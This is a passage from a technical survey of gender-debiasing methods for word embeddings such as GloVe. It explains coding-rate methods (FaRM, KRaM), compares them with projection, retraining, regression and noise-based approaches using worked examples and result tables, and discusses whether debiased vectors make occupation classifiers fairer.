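Suppose two male-labelled words lie at (1, 0) and two female-labelled words at (0, 1), with d = 2 and ε = 1. Over all four words, the average squared coordinate is 0.5 in each direction, so each direction contributes ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits and the overall rate is 1 bit. The male words alone have an average squared coordinate of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, which gives a rate of ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits. The female words have the same rate, so the within-group rate is also 0.79 bits. Knowing a word's gender lowers the rate by about 0.21 bits because it reveals where the vector lies.

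If each point instead holds one male and one female word, the overall rate is still 1.00, but each group now occupies both points, so the within-group rate rises to 1.00. Knowing a word's gender no longer saves any bits, and the word's position no longer reveals its gender.

### FaRM

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi turned this into a training goal. Their method, FaRM, short for Fairness-aware Rate Maximization, trains a neural network to produce new vectors that maximise

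J = R_c + R

A high within-group rate spreads out words that share a label, so they no longer form a compact group. A high overall rate keeps the vocabulary varied, which is meant to preserve other information. In the example, J rises from 1.79 to 2.00 when the words change places.

FaRM uses the mathematics of compression, but it lengthens the code for each group and also maximises the overall rate. The new embedding has as many numbers per word as the old one and needs at least as much storage. FaRM removes the saving that a compressor could make if it knew the group labels.

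Training rescales all vectors to the same length because the network could otherwise increase both rates by making every vector longer. The network for GloVe has four layers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi chose this number by trial and list the lack of a better procedure as a limitation. FaRM also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the gender of a larger share of the training words, the network removed less gender information.

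The objective does not guarantee that gender becomes unpredictable, because it depends only on how far the words spread in each direction, not on which side of zero they are. If the male words are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the female words are at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), both rates are 1.00, the highest possible for vectors of length 1 in two dimensions. Yet the sign of the sum of a word's coordinates still identifies its gender. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

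| Arrangement of the four words | Overall rate | Within-group rate | Is gender predictable? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Separate: male at (1, 0), female at (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Mixed: one of each gender at each point | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| Opposite: female vectors are the negatives of the male ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Collapsed: all four at (1, 0) | 0.79 | 0.79 | No |

Success therefore has to be shown by experiment. On GloVe, a neural network recovered gender with 53.9 percent accuracy from FaRM's vectors and 86.3 percent from INLP's, and the MDL was 24.6 for FaRM and 8.6 for INLP. Training evidently did not produce anything like the opposite arrangement. Part of FaRM's advantage was predictable because INLP targets only linear classifiers, but the result shows that a non-linear map can remove patterns that INLP leaves behind.

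FaRM left GloVe with a rank of 247, compared with 210 for INLP, but it lowered the correlation with human ratings on all 16 word similarity lists that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tried. For example, the correlation fell from 0.374 to 0.242 on SimLex-999 and from 0.817 to 0.488 on a classic list of 65 pairs. Embeddings can have a high rank and still lose much of their meaning, because a non-linear map can scatter words in many directions without keeping similar words together.

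They explain the loss with a theorem of Mazur and Ulam, which implies that a map from one such space onto another can preserve all distances only if it is linear apart from a shift. FaRM's network is non-linear, so it must distort some distances. A linear map could avoid this, but would leave non-linear traces of gender.

Systems that train on the vectors can partly adapt to the distortion. With FaRM's vectors, a part-of-speech tagger's score fell from 95.2 to 93.0, and a film-review classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 74.6%. Programs that rank words or documents by cosine similarity would probably degrade more, because computing the similarity involves no training that could adapt to the distortion.

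### Why minimising the overall rate collapses the vectors

When the user has a specific task, FaRM uses a different objective. It trains a classifier for the task, such as predicting a person's occupation, and adds

λ(R_c − R)

Here a *lower* overall rate is better. The within-group rate never exceeds the overall rate, so the within-group rate minus the overall rate is at most zero, and it reaches zero when both groups have the same spread in every direction. Reducing the overall rate draws the groups into the same compact region, where they overlap. The classifier must still tell a nurse from an engineer, which limits how far the groups can be compressed.

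A general-purpose embedding has no such task. In the four-word example, R_c − R is −0.21 for the separate arrangement and zero for both the mixed and the collapsed ones. The objective therefore does not favor the mixed arrangement over the collapsed one, even though the collapsed one makes all four words identical.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tried this objective on GloVe without a task. The probe's accuracy fell to 49.8 percent, which would look like perfect debiasing on its own, but the embedding's rank also fell from 300 to 2, so almost all other information was lost along with gender. FaRM avoids this loss on word vectors by adding the overall coding rate instead of subtracting it.

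### KRaM holds the overall rate steady

*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* argues that adding the overall rate also carries a risk. If the whole set of vectors expands, two groups can spread out internally and still remain apart, with a curved boundary between them. The method that the paper proposes, KRaM, short for Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer, therefore keeps the overall rate near its starting value, b. It maximises

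R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|

The second term is a penalty for moving away from b in either direction. An exact constraint, R(Z) = b, made training difficult. The first term is a new version of the within-group rate:

R(Z|K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ ⊙ K)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of ZZᵀ by the entry of K in the same position. With gender labels, K has a 1 for each pair of words that share a label and a 0 for every other pair. The formula therefore ignores similarities between the groups and measures only how varied the words are within each one. In the four-word example, it gives 1.00 for the separate arrangement and 1.17 for the mixed one, while the overall rate is 1.00 for both. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also describes KRaM as having one target that maximizes the within-group quantity and another that keeps the overall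 rate at its starting value.

For a continuous attribute such as age, each entry of K can be a number that falls as the difference between two labels grows, rather than a zero or one. FaRM and LEOPARD would first have to divide the attribute into groups. On artificial vectors generated from a continuous attribute, a probe's mean squared error in predicting the attribute rose from 0.006 to 0.109 with KRaM, but only to 0.068 with FaRM using binned values. Random vectors would give an error of 0.174. Gender association in an embedding is also continuous, since each word has its own position along the gender direction, but the GloVe experiment used the usual categories.

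Some evidence supports holding the overall rate steady. On the artificial data, maximising R(Z|K) alone raised the overall rate, and maximising R(Z|K) − R(Z) sharply lowered it. On GloVe, a higher target for the overall rate preserved more of each word's neighbours but made gender easier to recover. A larger penalty λ also made gender easier to recover, because training then gave less weight to separating words within each group. Like FaRM, KRaM is insensitive to signs, so the opposite and mixed arrangements both have an overall rate of 1.00 and an R(Z|K) of 1.17.

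The table gives the paper's results on GloVe, using the same measure of neighbour overlap as the LEOPARD experiments.

| Vectors | Probe accuracy | Neighbour overlap | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 100.0% | 1.00 | 300 |
| Random vectors | 50.2% | 0.50 | 300 |
| INLP | 86.3% | 0.85 | 210 |
| FaRM | 53.9% | 0.65 | 247 |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 246 |
| KRaM with a linear map | 67.0% | 0.73 | 130 |

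KRaM and FaRM perform about equally well. Their 1.3-point difference in accuracy is only a little more than one standard error, given roughly 4,400 male and female test words. KRaM's correlation on WordSim-353 was 0.48, compared with 0.50 for FaRM in FaRM's own study. Holding the overall rate steady therefore seems to matter little for GloVe, possibly because FaRM already gives all vectors the same length, which limits how far they can expand. KRaM's clearer advantage is that it can handle continuous attributes.

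INLP keeps far more of the original embedding than FaRM or KRaM, as measured by neighbour overlap, despite its lower rank. Its score of 0.85 is 70 percent of the way from a random arrangement to an unchanged one, while a score of 0.65 is only 30 percent of the way.

The linear version of KRaM helps separate the effect of the objective from that of the network. With a linear map, the coding-rate objective reduced accuracy to 67.0 percent, well below INLP's 86.3, but the resulting embeddings had a lower rank and preserved fewer neighbours. Using a non-linear map removed most of the remaining gender information and reduced overlap by a further 0.08.

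*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* also compared KRaM with methods that pursue the goal more directly, by estimating the mutual information between the new vectors and the old ones and subtracting the mutual information between the new vectors and gender. All four estimation methods tested destroyed most of the meaning in GloVe, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.19 on WordSim-353. KNIFE lowered the probe's accuracy to 50.2 percent, but its correlation was only 0.10. CLUB left gender easy to predict, with the probe still at 98.1 percent, and its correlation was only 0.06. The paper suggests that these methods fail because the network has to learn the estimates while it is also learning the new vectors. The coding rate doesn't have to be learned, because it can be calculated directly from the vectors.

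### Can someone undo the erasure?

Projection permanently discards coordinates. FaRM and KRaM instead learn a nonlinear map, which need not discard anything. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that such maps are in principle invertible and that training makes them only nearly non-invertible, whereas true erasure cannot be reversed. The KRaM paper describes its map as one-to-one. A one-to-one map preserves all the information about gender in the original vectors, however hard that information is to extract.

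The objection is correct about the theory, except that the networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and so can merge different inputs. The drop in rank from 300 to about 247 suggests that some information is lost. For a finite vocabulary, the method also differs less from projection than the theory suggests, because projecting 150,000 GloVe vectors to rank 125 will almost certainly leave all of them different. Anyone with both versions of the embedding could match the old and new vectors of *nurse*, whichever method produced them.

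For debiasing, it matters more whether a classifier can learn a rule for gender that works on new words. Neither FaRM nor KRaM proves that no such rule exists, and their probe accuracies, which Saillenfest and Lemberger closely reproduced, come from one type of neural network trained on several thousand labelled words. If the maps mostly scramble gender information instead of removing it, a system trained on millions of documents might recover it.

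## Other debiasing methods and how they compare

Projection, autoencoders and coding-rate methods all look for gender in finished vectors. Other methods change GloVe's training to keep stereotypes out of the vectors. A third group also changes finished vectors but uses other techniques, such as regression or random noise, to determine what to remove. No study has run all these methods on one embedding, so they cannot be fully ranked, but several studies allow narrower comparisons.

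### Reserving a coordinate for gender

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) introduced GN-GloVe, which retrains GloVe and reserves part of each vector for gender. The objective adds two terms to GloVe's usual error. The first pushes male words such as *father* and female words such as *mother* far apart in the reserved part. The second applies to neutral words and penalises

Σ (v · wₐ)²

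where wₐ is the rest of the word's vector and v is the average difference between male and female words in those coordinates. Users can delete the reserved part after training or, as *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out, keep it for tasks that need gender.

GN-GloVe needs the training text and lists of male and female words, and Kumar and colleagues note that it cannot repair an existing embedding. Without the part of each vector reserved for gender, profession words leaned 35 percent less towards either gender than in ordinary GloVe. Hard debiasing reduced the lean further, but GN-GloVe was better at telling definitional pairs such as *waiter* and *waitress* from stereotyped ones.

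The second term controls only the direction v. GloVe's own error term still draws *nurse* towards *midwife* and *matron* in all the other coordinates. This would explain why Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still recover nearly all the old gender labels.

### Training with a dictionary

An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, introduced DD-GloVe, which uses dictionary definitions as a neutral reference during training. Kaneko and Bollegala had already used definitions to correct vectors after training. An and colleagues object that a definition's vector is an average of word vectors, so biased word vectors produce a biased average. In ordinary GloVe, professions whose vectors leaned towards one gender tended to have definitions that leaned the same way. DD-GloVe starts from random vectors, so its definitions have no consistent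 bias at first.

The dictionary definitions are fairly gender-neutral. An and colleagues looked up 40 gender-stereotyped occupations in the Oxford online dictionary, and 39 of the definitions contained no gendered word. By contrast, 327 of 379 words that refer to one gender by definition had a gendered word in their definitions.

DD-GloVe changes GloVe's objective in four ways:

- It penalises the part of a word's vector that is at right angles to its definition's vector.
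- It penalises any difference between the word's component along the gender direction and its definition's component. *Queen* can therefore stay female, while *nurse* should become neutral.
- It penalises the distance between the word and its definition, to add meaning from the dictionary.
- It changes how much each pair of words counts in training. Pairs that lean towards the same gender count less, and pairs that lean towards opposite genders count more.

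The new weight for a pair is

1 − α × (sign of first word's lean) × (sign of second word's lean) × (larger bias of the two)

A word's lean is its cosine similarity with *she* minus its cosine similarity with *he*, and its bias is how far this lean is from its definition's lean. If *nurse* has a lean of 0.20 and its definition has a lean of 0.02, its bias is 0.18. If α is 0.5 and the other word in each pair is less biased than *nurse*, the weight is 0.91 for the pair *nurse* and *midwife*, and 1.09 for the pair *nurse* and *surgeon*.

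An and colleagues treat this as equivalent to changing how often the words occur together, but the target, log X, stays the same. A higher weight makes training fit the pair's real count more closely, even when that count is low, so it need not bring *nurse* and *surgeon* together. When the researchers tested the parts separately, the new weights reduced bias somewhat, but the penalty on the gender component contributed most.

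The method needs the training text, a dictionary and one pair of words, such as *she* and *he*. It finds 30 more words for each gender by comparing definitions. Most of these words make sense (*girl*, *wives*, *brother*, *gentleman*), though the lists also include *hens* and *yang*.

The WEAT effect size for mathematics and arts fell from 1.07 to 0.08, and for career and family from 1.74 to 1.25. Clustering accuracy for the most gendered words fell from 99.9 to 60.7 percent. The results depend heavily on the starting pair. With *mother* and *father* instead of *she* and *he*, the career and family effect size fell only to 1.71. An and colleagues attribute such differences to the dictionary, which, for example, also defines *man* as a human being of either sex.

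Accuracy on general analogies hardly changed, but the score on one of four tests of sorting words into categories fell from 83.5 to 76.0. An and colleagues did not train a classifier on the vectors, so the clustering result may understate how much gender information remains.

### Changing the influence of the source text

Another approach is to change the text GloVe learns from. Kumar and colleagues describe counterfactual data augmentation, which balances the training text by swapping pairs such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*. *It's All in the Name* proposed a variant that makes each swap with probability one half and also swaps first names.

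McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, leaves the text alone and changes how much each document counts. The method, SC-GloVe, works as follows:

1. Train GloVe in the usual way and compute a WEAT score.
2. Estimate how much each document contributes to that score. Retraining without each document in turn would take too long, so the method uses an approximation from *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*.
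3. Reduce the co-occurrence counts from documents that raise the score, and increase those from documents that lower it.
4. Estimate what the vectors of the words in the WEAT lists would have been with the new counts, and replace the old vectors.

This method needs the training text, divided into documents, and the word lists of a particular WEAT. On 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, the effect size fell from 0.58 to 0.46 for science and arts, and from 1.04 to 0.96 for instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words.

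These reductions are small, especially since the method was tuned to the same tests that measured them. The method also updates only the words in those tests. The lists for science and arts contain 32 words out of a vocabulary of 44,806, and *nurse* is not among them. Accuracy on analogies stayed at about 35 percent, but most of the vocabulary had not changed. McGovern presents the work as a proof of concept and acknowledges that each new bias test requires another run.

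### Subtracting what gendered words predict

*A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (Yang and Feng, 2020) applies regression to word vectors that have already been trained. Its method, half-sibling regression, treats the vectors for *mother* and *nurse* as half-siblings that share one parent, gender, and each have a second parent, the word's own meaning. If gender is all they share, then any part of the *nurse* vector that regression can predict from the *mother* vector must be gender information, and subtracting the prediction removes it.

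For each neutral word n, the program looks for weights b that minimise

|n − Sb|² + α|b|²

where the columns of S are the vectors of gendered words. It then replaces n with n − Sb. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, 300 independent gendered words could predict any 300-number vector exactly, and nothing would remain. The method needs only a list of gendered words and the finished vectors.

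Ding and colleagues object that gendered words share more than gender with neutral ones. Suppose the first coordinate of each word vector is gender and the second is care, with *mother* at (−0.6, 0.8), *father* at (0.6, 0.8) and *nurse* at (−0.5, 0.5). If α is zero and *mother* is the only predictor, the prediction for *nurse* is (−0.42, 0.56). Subtracting it leaves (−0.08, −0.06), so *nurse* loses its association with care as well as with gender. The difference *mother* − *father* is (−1.2, 0), which contains only gender. Using this difference as the predictor instead leaves *nurse* at (0, 0.5).

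Ding and colleagues' method, DeSIP, works with differences between the vectors of gendered word pairs. It represents each word as the sum of two vectors. The first is the original vector after projecting out 11 differences such as *he* − *she*. The second is an estimate of the word's vector from those of thousands of ordinary words, after a regression has removed the influence of pairs such as *bride* and *bridegroom*. DeSIP needs two lists of gendered pairs, but a second version replaces the longer list with nouns and adjectives that correlate with gender but whose influence the user accepts as legitimate.

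DeSIP has a causal framework, but it includes an ordinary projection that removes up to 11 directions. Ding and colleagues concede that adding the two vectors needs a more rigorous justification. In their tests, DeSIP lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.8 to 85.5 percent, while half-sibling regression lowered it to 90.6 percent.

### Adding noise

In *Bias Invariant Approaches for Improving Word Embedding Fairness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add a random number to every entry of every vector. The idea comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide whether a database contains a particular record. The method needs no text, word lists or labels.

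Adding noise to word vectors provably multiplies the expected cosine similarity of two words by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the vectors' lengths. Suppose two 300-dimensional vectors each have length 6, and the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation of 0.34. The noise adds about 300 × 0.34² = 35 to each squared length of 36, so the cosine shrinks to about 36/71, or 51 percent of its original value. On GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, noise of this size reduced an average WEAT statistic for gender, ethnicity and religion from 0.54 to 0.26.

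The proof applies equally to every pair of words, so *flower* and *pleasant* move apart as much as *nurse* and *she*. The WEAT effect size, which doesn't depend on the overall scale, fell less, from 0.97 to 0.70. It probably fell because noise makes words within each list vary more and so increases the denominator.

Averaging 100 female-labelled words also cuts the noise to a tenth of that in a single word, so a classifier trained on thousands of words may still find the stereotype. Liao and colleagues did not test this with a gender probe. Heavier noise lowered the score of a program that finds names in text from 88.5 to 82.7, so the method can make the embeddings substantially less useful without clearly making gender unrecoverable.

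They also trained word2vec vectors with only one or two bits per entry, a form of compression that uses no gender labels. The results are mixed, although they conclude that this improves fairness on every measure. With one-bit entries, the WEAT statistic fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for vectors trained on Wikipedia but rose from 0.12 to 0.41 for vectors trained on search queries.

### Taking directions from names

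First names differ by gender, ethnicity and generation, so the differences between their vectors might reveal several biases at once. In *Name-Based Embedding Debiasing* (July 2026), Cafferata and Beiró started with 12,447 names from American birth records. They sampled a million pairs, ran principal component analysis on the differences, and projected the components that explained the first 35 percent of the variance out of every word vector. The method needs a list of names but no information about the people who have them. The projection step is the same as in other methods, but the directions come from a new source.

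On GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words, the WEAT score for science and arts fell from 0.35 to 0.00. The score for Christian and Muslim terms compared with pleasant and unpleasant words fell from 1.21 to 0.43, although the method used no list of religious words. Agreement with human similarity ratings rose, for example from 0.44 to 0.49 on SimLex-999. Removing dominant directions often improves results on similarity tests, so this gain may have little to do with bias.

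Most of the gender information remained. A non-linear classifier recovered the old labels with 97.3 percent accuracy, down from 99.9 percent. Cafferata and Beiró say they aim to reduce harmful associations and that some gender information, as in *bra*, is legitimate. But the correlation between a profession's old bias and its new neighbours also fell only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.70.

### Warmth and competence

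The stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, describes stereotypes of any group by how warm and how competent people think its members are. A debiasing method based on this model removes the directions for warmth and competence instead of a separate direction for gender, race or age. It needs pairs of opposites such as *able* and *unable*, and lists of words for the groups.

In an early study quoted by Kocadag and colleagues, Omrani and colleagues tested word2vec with Dev and Phillips's Embedding Coherence Test, where 1 means that two groups rank other words in the same order. Partial projection off warmth and competence raised the score from 0.83 to 0.97 for gender, from 0.69 to 0.96 for race and from 0.30 to 0.95 for age. Full projection, which removes more, reached only 0.83, 0.74 and 0.34. The high scores for partial projection may not reflect less bias, because it also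 adds the same average vector to every word, and this test is known to respond to such shifts.

Kocadag and colleagues extended the method in 2026 to intersecting groups, such as Black women. They combined the vectors for each pair of gender and race words, either by adding them or by joining them end to end, and then reduced the warmth and competence components. On GloVe, the combined vectors scored 0.998 or higher on the study's version of the coherence test.

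Their version compares each group's ranking of warmth and competence words before and after debiasing. A method that changed nothing would score 1, so the result shows that the vectors kept their structure but does not measure how much bias remained. Adding vectors also cannot capture a stereotype specific to a combination. Projection is linear, so projecting the sum of *black* and *woman* gives the same vector as projecting each word and then adding them.

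### Erasure methods on the same GloVe vectors

Saillenfest and Lemberger's 2025 study compares the concept-erasure and coding-rate methods most directly, applying each to the same 21,996 GloVe vectors. It then tests whether a neural network can distinguish male-labelled from female-labelled words.

| Method | Non-linear probe accuracy | WordSim-353 correlation | Neighbour overlap | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
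| Original GloVe | 100.0% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 300 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 298 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 295 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 289 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 51.8% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 125 |

LEACE, which removes only linear information, preserves almost everything, including most of the gender information. The other three methods reduce the probe's accuracy to near chance, with only small differences among them. When the probe also had to identify neutral words, its accuracy was about 36 percent for all three, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

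The three methods differ more in how much meaning they keep. LEOPARD has the highest neighbour overlap. It also has the highest WordSim-353 correlation, but its lead of 0.06 or 0.07 is weaker evidence because the test used few word pairs.

LEOPARD achieves this with a rank of 125, less than half that of FaRM or KRaM, so rank is a poor measure of retained meaning. Rank counts a direction in full even if words hardly vary along it. It can also differ between implementations of the same method. FaRM had a rank of 247 in its original study and 295 here, but its probe accuracy and neighbour overlap barely changed.

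This comparison comes from the paper that introduced LEOPARD, which could have favoured its own method. However, its versions of FaRM and KRaM performed about as well as the originals, so it does not seem to have weakened them. The displayed LEOPARD result was also chosen from 11 ranks, but this matters little because cascaded LEOPARD beat both rivals on all three measures at ranks 125, 100, 75 and 50. Cascaded LEOPARD runs LEACE first, but doing the same before FaRM or KRaM brought no clear improvement. A more serious limitation is that the paper tested FaRM and KRaM at only one setting each, although KRaM's settings also trade erasure against preserving meaning.

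### Regression, retraining and autoencoders

Ding and colleagues compared a different set of methods, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The classifier is a non-linear support vector machine, and the WEAT column gives the effect size for career and family.

| Method | Clustering accuracy | Classifier accuracy | WEAT | WordSim-353 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1.91 | 0.620 |
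| Hard debiasing | 80.5% | 90.7% | 1.69 | 0.621 |
| Gender-preserving autoencoder | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1.91 | 0.600 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 98.2% | 0.75 | 0.629 |
| Half-sibling regression | 94.1% | 90.6% | 1.56 | 0.655 |
| DeSIP (first version) | 79.1% | 85.5% | 1.46 | 0.686 |

The autoencoder left gender as easy to recover as before. This fits the argument that an autoencoder's code must keep the stereotypes for the decoder to rebuild the original vectors.

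The other methods rank differently depending on the measure. GN-GloVe has by far the lowest WEAT score, yet the classifier recovers almost all of its gender labels. Half-sibling regression matches hard debiasing on the classifier but leaves the words easier to cluster.

DeSIP does best on three of the four measures, but it is Ding and colleagues' own method, and the classifier's accuracy is still 85.5 percent, far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. That figure cannot be compared with LEOPARD's 51.8 percent because the studies used different vectors, labelled words and classifiers.

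### Why results from different papers do not combine

GN-GloVe appears in several studies, so its scores show how much the results depend on the experiment.

| Study | WEAT, career and family: GloVe → GN-GloVe | Clustering: GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ding and colleagues | 1.91 → 0.75 | 100.0% → 85.6% |
| An and colleagues | 1.74 → 1.80 | 99.9% → 99.8% |
| Cafferata and Beiró | 1.27 → 1.04 | 98.9% → 86.6% |

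GN-GloVe removes more than half of the WEAT effect in the first study and none in the second. An and colleagues chose their most gendered words using the difference between *boy* and *girl*, while Ding and colleagues used *he* and *she*. Cafferata and Beiró clustered 500 words, half as many as Ding and colleagues. Their WEAT scores also seem to be sums of associations, since some exceed 2, the maximum for an effect size. Together, these choices can change whether a method appears to work, though none is clearly wrong.

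Similarity scores are also hard to compare across studies, because even unmodified GloVe gets 0.62 on WordSim-353 in Ding and colleagues' study and 0.80 in Cafferata and Beiró's.

Liao and colleagues report poor results for vectors labelled HSR, a common abbreviation for half-sibling regression. Those results do not apply to Yang and Feng's method, because the vectors come from a different method, which uses stop words such as *the* to remove noise.

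Some evidence comes from researchers testing other people's methods. An and colleagues found a clustering accuracy of 56.3 percent for Double-Hard Debias, close to the 55.5 percent its inventors reported. They found no improvement with Kaneko and Bollegala's dictionary-based autoencoder, which scored 99.9 percent. The evidence on hard debiasing is less consistent. A classifier recovered gender from hard-debiased GloVe with 90.7 percent accuracy in Ding and colleagues' study and 97.5 percent in Cafferata and Beiró's.

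*Comparing Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embedding* (2023) compared half-sibling regression, RAN-Debias, the gender-preserving autoencoder, GN-GloVe and other methods on GloVe. No method did best in every analysis, and none completely removed gender from neutral words. Every method did improve on the original GloVe, a finding more favourable to the autoencoder than Ding and colleagues' results. The study did not cover LEOPARD, which appeared two years later.

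## Whether debiased vectors make fairer systems

Probes, WEAT and similarity tests measure properties of word vectors, but a job applicant is affected only by the decisions of the system that uses them. A stereotype in the vectors may not affect those decisions, and the system may learn a stereotype from its training examples even if the vectors contain none. Debiasing the vectors therefore helps the applicant only if it changes the system's decisions.

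### Measuring the fairness of decisions

The most common test in this research is occupation classification. A program reads a short biography and predicts the person's job, and researchers compare its results for women and men. Suppose a test set contains 100 women and 100 men, all of them nurses or surgeons, and the program identifies these numbers correctly:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nurses | 76 of 80 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
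| Surgeons | 14 of 20 (70%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |

The percentages are true-positive rates (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the program assigns to it. The TPR gap is the women's rate minus the men's, which is 0.25 for nurses and −0.25 for surgeons. Equality of opportunity means a gap of zero. To summarize many occupations in one number, some studies average the absolute gaps, and others take the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. Both methods give 0.25 here. Studies also correlate each occupation's gap with its share of women. A high correlation means the program does best on people who fit the stereotype.

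Demographic parity compares predictions without using the correct answers. The program predicts "nurse" for 82 women and 18 men, and "surgeon" for 18 women and 82 men. The rates for women and men differ by 0.64 in each occupation, for a total of 1.28, where zero would mean parity. A third measure, predictive parity, compares precision. Of the people the program calls nurses, 93 percent of the women and 78 percent of the men are nurses.

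These measures can give different results. A program that made no errors would have no TPR gap, but its parity difference would be 1.20 because the real jobs differ that much. A program that called everyone a nurse would score zero on both and be useless, so a fairness score means little without an accuracy score. Using the TPR gap also assumes that the labels are correct. That is reasonable for biographies, but less so for past hiring decisions, which may have been unfair.

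### The case for debiasing the inputs

The argument that debiased vectors make systems fairer has four premises:

1. Systems make unfair decisions partly because they use gender associations in their word vectors.
2. Debiasing removes those associations.
3. The system cannot pick up the same bias from somewhere else.
4. The debiased vectors keep enough information for the task.

If all four hold, replacing the vectors makes decisions fairer with few drawbacks. Much of the research on debiasing assumed this. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work confirming that less biased embeddings lead to less biased applications.

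The first premise has direct support. When researchers changed only the GloVe vectors in a biography classifier, the TPR gap changed too. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) also reports that manipulating bias in a language model's input embeddings affected its bias in later tasks. The second premise holds only in part, since stereotyped words still group together after projection, and only the stronger erasure methods reduce a neural network to near-chance accuracy. The last two premises depend on the system and the task.

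### Debiased GloVe in a biography classifier

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) used 397,340 web biographies covering 28 occupations. A neural network took a 100-dimensional GloVe vector for each word as input and predicted the person's occupation. The vectors stayed fixed, so training could not reintroduce a stereotype into them.

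They compared ordinary GloVe with hard debiasing, which exempts gendered words such as *he* and *she*, and with strong debiasing, which exempts no words. Strong debiasing removes the component along the gender direction from every word's vector, then gives both words in a gendered pair, such as *he* and *she*, the same vector. They also tested each step separately, and tested deleting gendered words from the text without changing the vectors.

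| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap | Gender predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Projection of every word only | 81.5% | 0.103 | not reported |
| Merging of pairs only | 81.7% | 0.080 | not reported |

The last column shows how often a second classifier could predict the person's gender from the network's internal summary of the biography. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 54 percent of the time.

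Hard debiasing made the gap nearly a third wider. Prost and colleagues attribute this to a loss of noise. About 95 percent of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components partly hide the few words that state the person's gender. Suppose a biography has 20 words, one of them a pronoun that contributes 0.4 to the total gender component if it is *she* and −0.4 if it is *he*. The other 19 words together contribute anything from −1 to 1, depending on the topic, so it is hard to tell the person's gender from the total. Hard debiasing sets the 19 contributions to zero and leaves the pronoun, so the total is always 0.4 or −0.4.

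The biographies fit this account. The average gender component was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. When Prost and colleagues counted only the gendered words, the distributions separated clearly.

The third premise therefore fails for hard debiasing. The network could infer the person's gender from the pronouns and learn the link between gender and occupation from its training examples, even without a stereotype in the vector for *surgeon*. Projecting every word did not solve the problem either, probably because *he* and *she* still differ in directions other than g.

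Strong debiasing narrowed the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence that a change to GloVe can make a classifier fairer. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because Prost and colleagues report only one result for each version, and the test set contains only about 40 people of the rarer gender in occupations such as yoga teacher.

### Erasing gender from whole biographies

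Later experiments with FaRM and LEOPARD used one vector for each biography instead of one for each word. The vector came from BERT or from summing fastText word vectors, so these experiments show how erasure affects a classifier but do not test GloVe.

With BERT vectors, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that FaRM reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.6 to 55.6 percent, close to guessing. The root-mean-square TPR gap fell from 0.171 to 0.079, but accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9 to 55.8 percent. Profession accuracy fell just as much with fastText vectors, from 79.9 to 54.8 percent.

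INLP, which removes only linear information, left gender recoverable from the same BERT vectors with 94.9 percent accuracy. Yet it narrowed the TPR gap to 0.096 and kept profession accuracy at 77.8 percent, achieving about four fifths of FaRM's reduction in the gap with an eighth of the loss in accuracy. Making gender unrecoverable is evidently a different goal from making decisions fairer, and a classifier may rely mostly on the gender information that is easiest to use.

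Saillenfest and Lemberger ran LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM on BERT vectors of 768 numbers. The correlation in the table is between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Vectors | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation | Parity difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original BERT | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 350 | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 250 | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
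| Cascaded LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

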